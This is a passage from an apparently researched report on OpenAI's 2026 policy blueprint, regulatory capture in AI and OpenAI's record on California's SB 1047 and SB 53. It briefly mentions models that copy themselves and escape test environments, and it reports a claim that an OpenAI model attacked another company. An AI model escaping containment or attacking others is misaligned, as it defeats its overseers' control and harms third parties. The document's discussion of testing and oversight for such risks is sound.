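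When OpenAI published the paper, it offered the ideas as "a starting point for discussion", not as "a comprehensive or final set of recommendations", and invited others to refine, challenge or choose among them. That is a fair defence against complaints about missing detail, but it works less well against complaints about missing subjects, because people who choose from OpenAI's list will not find antitrust on it. Velasco described the paper as "an agenda-setting exercise", and an interested party has the most influence through a non-binding document when it chooses which subjects to include.

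### Too much superintelligence, or too little?

Critics also disagreed about OpenAI's premise. Salvaggio thinks the company talks about a future of abundance to avoid questions about present problems, such as the lawsuits authors and journalists have brought against it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI does not take its own premise seriously. He argues that it announces machines that outperform the smartest humans, but then offers the kind of document that might accompany the arrival of the car or the internet.

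Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, was glad that OpenAI mentioned "loss of alignment or control". But he did not think research fellowships on containing a dangerous system were an adequate response. He wanted OpenAI to say openly that the work is "horribly dangerous" and that the company would prefer a slower global pace. None of the blueprint's 20 ideas is a general slowdown, which supports his criticism.

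Salvaggio's charge that the problems are imaginary already looked weak that week. Anthropic had just joined with leading cybersecurity companies to repair thousands of previously unknown software flaws that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found. Attackers could also use such a model to find flaws.

### Free-market groups, unions and Congress

Nicastro's review was more favourable than its headline. He agreed that health insurance tied to a job stops people from changing jobs, and he preferred OpenAI's call for more energy supply to a national moratorium on new data centres. He objected to the proposals on taxes and redistribution, citing Cato Institute research that associates higher corporate tax rates with less research spending and fewer patents. That research concerns corporate taxes in general, so it is weaker evidence about a tax aimed at unusually high returns from AI.

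He also argued that a government whose state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt should not manage a wealth fund. The comparison is loose because a fund that pays out only its returns doesn't owe the fixed benefits that put pension plans in debt. Politicians could still invest the fund's money badly.

In June, Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected almost the whole approach. He argued that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships tie government to a few dominant firms, and that smaller companies suffer most from the paperwork. He doubted that "temporary" safety nets would ever end, and wanted insurance and contracts to handle more of the risk. Crews and Nemitz both fear that government and the largest AI companies will become too close, but Nemitz would prevent this with binding law, while Crews would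 keep government out.

Callinan, speaking for his union, thought many of the proposals deserved serious engagement, and he embarrassed Irish ministers by observing that a technology company had said more about shorter working weeks than they had. But "the messenger matters", he wrote, because OpenAI was asking governments to absorb disruption that its own products would cause. At the end of April, Liz Shuler, president of the US union federation AFL-CIO, called for immediate laws on AI and said "it is a right now issue", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She was speaking about AI generally, but her urgency is hard to reconcile with a plan in which extra help for workers starts only after disruption passes a threshold.

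In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than OpenAI. Value The Markets' *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans* describes his rival plan as a 50% tax on the shares of leading AI firms. Under Altman's old formula of 2.5% a year, a fund that kept all its shares would take 20 to 30 years to own half of a company.

### The New Yorker investigation

On the morning of the launch, the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the reporters had obtained memos about Altman compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI. One memo opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying".

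Sutskever and Amodei both left to start AI companies of their own, and Amodei runs Anthropic, so neither is a neutral witness. Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that neither set of documents contains a smoking gun. They described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them. Several of the allegations, which Mowshowitz quotes at length along with the replies, matter to anyone weighing Altman's advice on policy:

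- **Safety resources.** In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that was to keep superintelligent AI under control. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team the next year. It disputes the researchers' belief that it saved the better hardware for work that made money.
- **The Microsoft deal.** OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came close to building human-level AI safely. Amodei's notes say that Altman agreed to protect this clause, then denied that the deal let Microsoft block such a merger, until Amodei read the provision aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.
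- **China.** In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. He promised one official evidence and never sent it. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.
- **The 2023 inquiry.** After the board fired Altman and he returned, an outside investigation produced no written report. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined afterwards had heard its findings orally. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

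The China story is the most relevant to lawmakers, because in it Altman makes a factual claim to officials to support a request for public money.

Altman gave a longer answer on Friday 10 April, hours after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. Nobody was hurt. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he called the article "incendiary", admitted to being conflict-averse and to handling himself badly with the old board, and apologised to people he had hurt. It reports no reply from him on the computing pledge or the Microsoft clause. PC Gamer quotes him as writing that OpenAI wanted "to be a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

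The New Yorker's investigation made sincerity a central question for some reviewers. Goldman reported that many readers were asking how far to trust OpenAI's words and motives. Salvaggio suggested that the blueprint continued a pattern described in the article, of public statements contradicted in private. Mowshowitz reviewed the article and the blueprint in one post, and his verdicts were "No trust" and "No deal". But Nicastro, Callinan, Gardels and Nemitz did not mention the investigation in their reviews, and Nemitz's doubts came from OpenAI's lobbying.

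Distrust of Altman is also a reason to support part of the blueprint. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. His answer was no. Readers who agree have a reason to want the pre-release audits OpenAI proposed, along with a power to stop a release, which OpenAI did not spell out.

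## Should AI companies help write the rules that bind them?

Nobody in Semafor's April 2026 debate wanted government to write AI rules without hearing from the companies. Jeff Hauser, the contributor most hostile to the industry, said officials should collect as much information from corporations as they can. The contributors disagreed about what else companies should be allowed to do, such as propose the wording, choose what the rules cover or decide how strict they should be.

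### Hauser, Chilukuri and Leamer

Hauser said American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should believe them when they claim to serve the public. He thought this was doubly true of AI because the largest shareholders are often foreign sovereign wealth funds or authoritarian oligarchs. He concluded that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

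Who owns the shares matters less than Hauser suggests, since a company owned entirely by American pension funds would also prefer a lenient audit. But his general point about motive is sound, and even Altman accepts part of the conclusion. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a blog post from that April in which Altman wrote that it was important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies".

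Giving officials information is hard to separate from helping to write the rules. Suppose officials ask how soon a developer could report that a model had escaped a test environment, and the company answers 15 days. The company has described its operations, but it has also suggested a deadline for the law. Hauser's principle can work if officials choose the number themselves, ask other people about it and publish what the company told them. A ban on suggesting text would achieve little, because a company could include the same text in its answer to a question.

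Vivek Chilukuri worries more about officials who don't know enough. He said governments are so far behind that they often don't know which questions to ask. Companies know more than outsiders about what new models can do, how well the tests work and how training is changing, and rules that ignored this knowledge could fail or cause harm. Incident reporting supports his point, because it depends on the developer's own logs.

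But understanding how a model behaves is not enough to decide how much risk the public should accept from it. An engineer can report that a safeguard stops nine in ten dangerous requests, but whether that is good enough for a release is a political decision, and the developer has a financial interest in it. Part of the knowledge gap also exists because companies choose what to disclose. A law could require them to hand over test results without giving them a role in drafting the rules. Chilukuri himself called narrowing the gap "paramount", and he blamed the campaign finance system and the revolving door between government and industry for undermining the trust that cooperation needs.

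Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president helps to fund. He called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance, and said that excluding them would lead to "ignorant policy". Nobody in the debate held that companies should be excluded, since Hauser would let them give evidence. Leamer added that academics, analysts and voters should also take part. He asked for a "national framework", a phrase close to the title of the White House plan to override state AI laws.

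Leamer said new industries have a long and successful history of helping to shape policy, but gave no example. Aviation provides evidence for and against his claim. In the 1920s American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules, and Congress passed them in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Decades later the Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its work certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

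### What counts as regulatory capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want things that only the state can grant, especially control over who may enter their market, and politicians want votes and money. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms, while its cost is spread over millions of customers who each lose too little to organise against it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had let in no new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

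Stigler's theory fits industries that want strict rules for newcomers better than those that want weak rules or none, so later scholars widened it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for industry influence that weakens regulation.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss also tried to stop people from using "capture" for any rule they disliked. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection they edited in 2013, Carpenter set a demanding standard of proof. An accuser must define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could have caused it. If OpenAI asks for incident reporting and Congress requires it, that alone doesn't prove capture, because the public may also benefit.

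By this standard, many accusations are incomplete. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), for example, cites as its most recent case of capture a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret "high-risk" narrowly. The white paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted and did, but establishing capture would also require evidence that it changed the law and that the public was worse off.

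Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Abolishing a weakly captured agency would therefore leave people worse off.

Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. The law professor Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies gain an advantage by supplying more technical material than officials can check. James Kwak, writing about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, described cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people, know them socially or see themselves as part of the same group. Frontier AI meets all three conditions under which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the risk is greater: technology moves fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms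 hold most of the resources.

### What studies of AI policy have found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people close to AI policy how companies influence it. They defined capture much as Carpenter does, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts at European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei promised anonymity, asked what the companies wanted from policy, and showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence.

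Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Most feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors, although Wei and colleagues note that this is what most commentators on AI mean by "capture". One interviewee doubted that companies were seeking such an advantage, since they had not yet commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Another thought regulatory barriers mattered little compared with training runs that cost a billion dollars.

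Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews. Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Industry's influence over universities through money and computing power came up in ten, and companies withholding information or releasing it selectively came up in nine. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. This complicates Chilukuri's case, because the knowledge that makes companies useful to officials also helps them win arguments that aren't really technical.

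The study is limited by its small, non-random sample and its reliance on what interviewees believed companies were doing. It is also dated, because it was done before Leading the Future existed, when only four experts called donations an important channel. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, fairness and preventing harm, so they may disagree about whether a given policy is a sensible compromise or a sign of capture.

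In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in news articles published around large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the industry's methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show that companies use these methods, but it is weaker evidence that a particular law became worse as a result, and it leaves out whatever reporters did not see.

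*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of Wagner's theory. When a federal agency proposes a rule or requests information, anyone may send a written comment, and companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with research. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

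Businesses cited fewer sources than all other groups of commenters except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert raised information overload.

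Their data give two reasons not to clear the industry. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the detailed legal argument to them. And when businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Citation counts also don't measure persuasion. Comments are public, and a company that can make its case in a private meeting may not need to cite many sources in them.

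### Blocking rules

People often use "capture" for three different accusations against AI companies: that they block rules, that they design rules to burden rivals, and that they propose distant rules to draw attention away from present ones. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a company that defeats a licensing bill is not using that bill to keep out start-ups. The same company might still fight a state law one year and back a federal licence the next.

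Wei's interviewees worried most about companies blocking regulation. In August 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. That is a clear public commitment, but OpenAI's conduct on earlier bills gives critics some reason to wait for proof.

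Some bills are bad, so a company's opposition to a bill is not enough to show capture. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had mixed feelings about California's 2024 safety bill. He said its precise testing requirements would quickly become out of date. An official with no stake in the company could make the same objection. It then matters whether the company offers a workable alternative or just wants the bill to fail.

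The best evidence that a company is blocking regulation would be that it lobbied or paid to defeat a rule that would cost it money, while offering nothing of similar strength in its place. A gap between its public and private positions would also count, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. The accusation would look weak if the company spent money and political favours to pass a binding rule, with penalties, that made it change what it was doing. When a federal law preempts state laws, one can compare the legal duties before and after. If the federal law replaces ten state duties with two easier ones, a company that lobbied for it has blocked regulation, even though it can say it supported a law.

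### Burdening rivals

Some regulatory costs are much the same for every company. Suppose that our two invented companies, the frontier developer Alder and the 20-employee start-up Birch, each keep a tenth of their sales as profit. Suppose also that a new law requires every developer to pay for an audit, a security team and regular reports, at a cost of $5 million a year regardless of the company's size.

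| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.05% | 25% |
| Result after the law | $995 million profit | $3 million loss |

Birch would have to raise its prices, find new investors or close. But Alder has lost $5 million too, so it gains only if it wins enough of its rivals' customers. If Birch closes and Alder takes half of its sales at a 10% profit, Alder gains $1 million a year. Five companies like Birch would have to close for Alder to break even. If the extra customers cost little to serve and Alder keeps half of the new sales as profit, it would break even after Birch alone closed.

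Small changes in the law would remove Alder's advantage. Exempting developers with less than $500 million in sales would eliminate Birch's cost. A fee of 0.05% of sales, the same share Alder pays, would cost Birch $10,000. The fairest way to judge a company's motives is therefore by its position on exemptions. Open-source projects need separate attention because they may have powerful models and almost no sales.

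This worry grew in July 2026, when the heads of several leading companies published plans for regulation. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

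David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had made the best-known accusation of this kind nine months earlier. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

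Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) stressed how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, so neither man was a disinterested judge of what start-ups needed.

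Anthropic's record at that point didn't fit the charge well. Nolan notes that it was the only major AI lab to support SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. That law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic was supporting a burden on itself and its largest competitors. Amodei told KQED that he liked this distinction between large and small developers because Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors or even be "accused of stifling competition". Anthropic also sells its models to start-ups and would lose customers if they failed. And it is hard to blame the company for state laws far from its safety agenda, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.

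Sacks had a better case by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on advanced chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), both of which help Chinese companies build powerful open-weight models. He did not ask for a complete ban on open-weight models. These controls may be good for national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from rivals whose models anyone can download and run. When Sacks repeated his accusation in August, Fortune (2026) explained it as a claim that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. "Only" goes too far, since OpenAI and Google could follow them too.

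Accusing a company of regulatory capture can also be a way of lobbying. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how companies make this accusation to defeat regulation they dislike. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that AI warnings serve to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, which has released models for anyone to download, stands to benefit from this argument. The day after Amodei's proposal, Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

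Another objection is historical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors, and predicts that many other groups whose work AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, will put pressure on an AI regulator. This usefully corrects Stigler, who wrote about industries such as airlines and trucking. But officials have compared few software companies' products to weapons, so the past may be a poor guide.

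Drafts or emails in which a large developer opposed an exemption for small firms would strongly support the accusation. So would evidence that a company had asked government to make its existing practices compulsory, a pattern one of Wei's interviewees described. Such a rule costs the company almost nothing, while competitors have to catch up. The accusation is less plausible if a company accepts costs that small firms escape. Because many start-ups would fail even without a new law, researchers could assess a law's effect by comparing closures and new entrants above and below its size threshold after it takes effect.

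### Drawing attention from present rules

In April, The New Republic argued that OpenAI's blueprint did not seem designed to get its ambitious proposals enacted. The magazine noted that data centres faced a backlash around the country and that limits on building them could soon become a real possibility. Leicht made a version of the same charge in the remark about "regulatory nihilism".

Six months later Kate Aronoff made a different complaint in the same magazine. Altman had been giving interviews after a series of scandals at OpenAI, and had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. According to the standfirst of Aronoff (2026), *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies.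 This applies to Altman's critics as well as his admirers, since a long argument about whether he is honest can also use up time that lawmakers might spend deciding who should inspect his models.

Campaigners' reaction in September complicates the accusation. That month the heads of frontier companies sharpened their warnings and called for a "pause" in AI development. A pause would be a long way off if it required every major competitor, including those in China, to agree to stop. On 14 September Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reported on advocates who objected to letting the executives regulate themselves. Their objection is to who would be in charge, and it doesn't require believing that the danger is a distraction.

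Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement from the digital rights group on the same day, shows the difference. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself or craft policy for humanity. But she believed the executives' warnings that the technology was dangerous, and she wanted Congress to pass strict rules at once, without undermining open-source models or "entrenching the largest players". The warnings gave her another argument for regulating AI now, even if they were meant to divert attention from doing so.

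A subtler kind of diversion keeps regulation under discussion but shifts attention to rules that companies find easier to accept. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. One of Wei's interviewees complained that attention to generated text and images lets the use of AI in policing and warfare escape notice.

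Distraction is the hardest of the three accusations to prove, because it depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done. An internal plan to change the subject would be the clearest proof. Timing could also be evidence, if a company announced a grand proposal whenever a committee was about to vote on a modest bill that its lobbyists opposed. One would then have to check whether the committee dropped the bill. The April blueprint is mixed evidence, since it included modest rules such as incident reporting. If a company pressed for such a rule while promoting its more distant ideas, distraction would be a poor explanation of its behaviour.

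### Remedies and where they could fail

Public testing staff would address Chilukuri's problem directly. If the government employed enough people who could test frontier models, it would not have to accept a company's description of what a model can do. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, for this reason. Pay is an obvious weakness, because a good tester can earn far more at a frontier company. Access is another, because testers can't examine a model that its developer withholds. They would need a legal right to see it before release.

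Technical staff may also bring the industry's outlook with them. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study thought technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that experts prevent bad laws or that they share the companies' assumptions. Who pays them also matters. Another interviewee described government roles that exist only because an outside party funds them, and a company that pays for an official's advisers gains inexpensive access to policy discussions.

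Disclosing meetings and draft texts would let outsiders see what companies ask for. Federal lobbying reports give total spending and list issues, but companies don't have to publish the wording they propose or a record of each meeting. The public saw the AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress because Politico published it in October 2026. An opinion piece in Common Dreams complained that Altman was in closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill days after an OpenAI model had attacked another company. Nobody can calculate what share of Congress's meetings on AI are with industry. The European Commission already registers the meetings of its senior members, so one of Wei's interviewees could report that 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

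Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected disclosure of meetings to help only slightly. Companies could still make their requests through a trade association, by phone or at a dinner that doesn't count as a meeting. Disclosure could also come too late. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because officials frame it then, and that powerful companies could be more involved at that stage. A useful law would require lawmakers to publish outside drafts when they receive them, though some lawmakers would then ask for advice orally.

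Limits on officials moving to industry would reduce the reward for pleasing a future employer. Former senators must already wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members and senior staff must wait one, but they can still advise a company's lobbyists in private. One of Wei's experts predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Longer bans would make such moves less attractive, but they would also discourage the engineers a public testing body needs from spending a few years in government.

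A government agency could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sell bonds pay for their own ratings, and rating agencies had given top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign the rating agencies, but the final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

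Even assigned auditors would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to. Officials could also come to depend on a handful of audit firms, much as they now depend on the developers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote, proposes that governments license private regulators and let AI companies choose among them. It concedes that regulators paid by AI companies might help them cheat on the government's goals, and that officials would need robust funding to supervise the private regulators.

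## Did OpenAI's record on earlier bills match its proposals?

Two days after the April blueprint came out, Salvaggio said it "proposes concepts OpenAI helped kill in California". He meant SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to undergo audits and report incidents. He was mostly right about those two measures, though the blueprint left out some of the bill's toughest parts. OpenAI's record on other bills is mixed. It was weakest in April, when the company was backing an Illinois bill to limit its liability for catastrophes, and it improved noticeably in May.

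### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. Hendrix (2023) published the session the same day in *Transcript*. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman first proposed a new federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Second, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape, before release. Third, audits by independent experts would be compulsory.

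This went further than the blueprint's audits, since OpenAI's summary does not make a release depend on passing them.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese competition had grown. But an agency that can refuse licences is meant to slow companies down sometimes.

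### Europe

Altman began to sound less keen on binding rules within days of his first testimony. In late May 2023 he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, the EU's general AI law. He withdrew the threat the same week.

The next dispute was over the code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act. Nemitz cites a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. The groups found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the code, and that its duties on copyright and discrimination became weaker. Because five companies were involved, it is unclear how much of the weakening was due to OpenAI. The trade publication PYMNTS also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission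 to weaken the code.

OpenAI then announced that it would sign the code, while Meta refused. OpenAI seems to have bargained over the terms before accepting them, which is ordinary lobbying. This also contradicts the blueprint less than the American cases do, because none of the blueprint's 20 ideas covers copyright or discrimination.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

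Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but opposed the bill for three reasons:

- Weapons risks are a matter of national security, and federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. States that hired their own specialists would spread scarce talent thinner.
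- A patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and weaken the United States against China.
- Engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true. Kwon objected to giving the state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models responsibility for weapons risks, but he had no specific complaint about the audits, the reporting deadline or the protection of whistleblowers.

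The warning about companies leaving was the weakest of the three. The bill defined developers by the models they trained, so moving to Texas would not by itself have exempted OpenAI. The argument about federal expertise was better, because a state attorney general can't easily judge whether a model helps somebody build a nuclear weapon. But the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and Congress had passed no such law. Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, none of which, as he described them, would have imposed requirements on developers. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and the others concerned research computing and AI education.

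Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill, as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

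Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Nemitz credits OpenAI, Meta and several Democrats in Congress with helping secure the veto. OpenAI's lobbying probably helped, but Newsom did not adopt the company's main argument. In his veto message, he faulted the bill for singling out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them, and he rejected the idea that California had no role in national security risks from AI.

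### The bill and the blueprint side by side

| Subject | SB 1047 | April blueprint | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public | Audits before and after release for a "narrow set" of models, at some future date | Same idea, later start |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To unnamed authorities, near misses included; no deadline | Close |
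| Safety protocols | Written before training, with a means of shutdown; no release at unreasonable risk | Coordinated response plans for dangerous systems | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who go to the state; an anonymous channel inside the company | No proposal | None |
| Public computing | A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state funded it | Affordable access to AI; AI-enabled research labs | Partial |
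| Liability | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties based on training cost | No proposal | None |

OpenAI's blueprint would have auditors examine the riskiest models before each release, which is stricter in one respect than the annual compliance audits SB 1047 would have required. Its incident provisions also include near misses, while SB 1047 covered only events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI therefore can't say that it opposed these ideas in 2024 because they went too far.

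Salvaggio also compares CalCompute with the "Right to AI". They are less alike than he suggests, because a public cluster would let a university train its own model, while subsidised access might just pay for the university's ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI was not against public computing in 2024, since one of the three federal bills in Kwon's letter, the CREATE AI Act, would have widened access to AI research resources.

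OpenAI's April proposals did not include whistleblower protections or liability, so its record on those provisions does not contradict them. The omission still matters, because a developer that supports audits without these provisions accepts inspection but would pay little for ignoring the results. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those fines would have been up to $100 million and $300 million. The bill would also have let employees report violations to the attorney general without losing their jobs.

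### SB 53 and the subpoena

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener later introduced a narrower bill, which Anthropic endorsed.

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed on OpenAI's behalf that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, but the proposal would have given developers a way to avoid its requirements. Lehane argued that California should not duplicate what other democracies already required, and that federal bodies could run tests that no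 state could. He also wanted exemptions for start-ups.

The EU half of the proposal was reasonable, because the EU code contained requirements similar to those California was considering. The federal half would have made the law largely ineffective. CAISI's agreements were voluntary and OpenAI already had one, so the company would have complied with California's safety law before the law existed.

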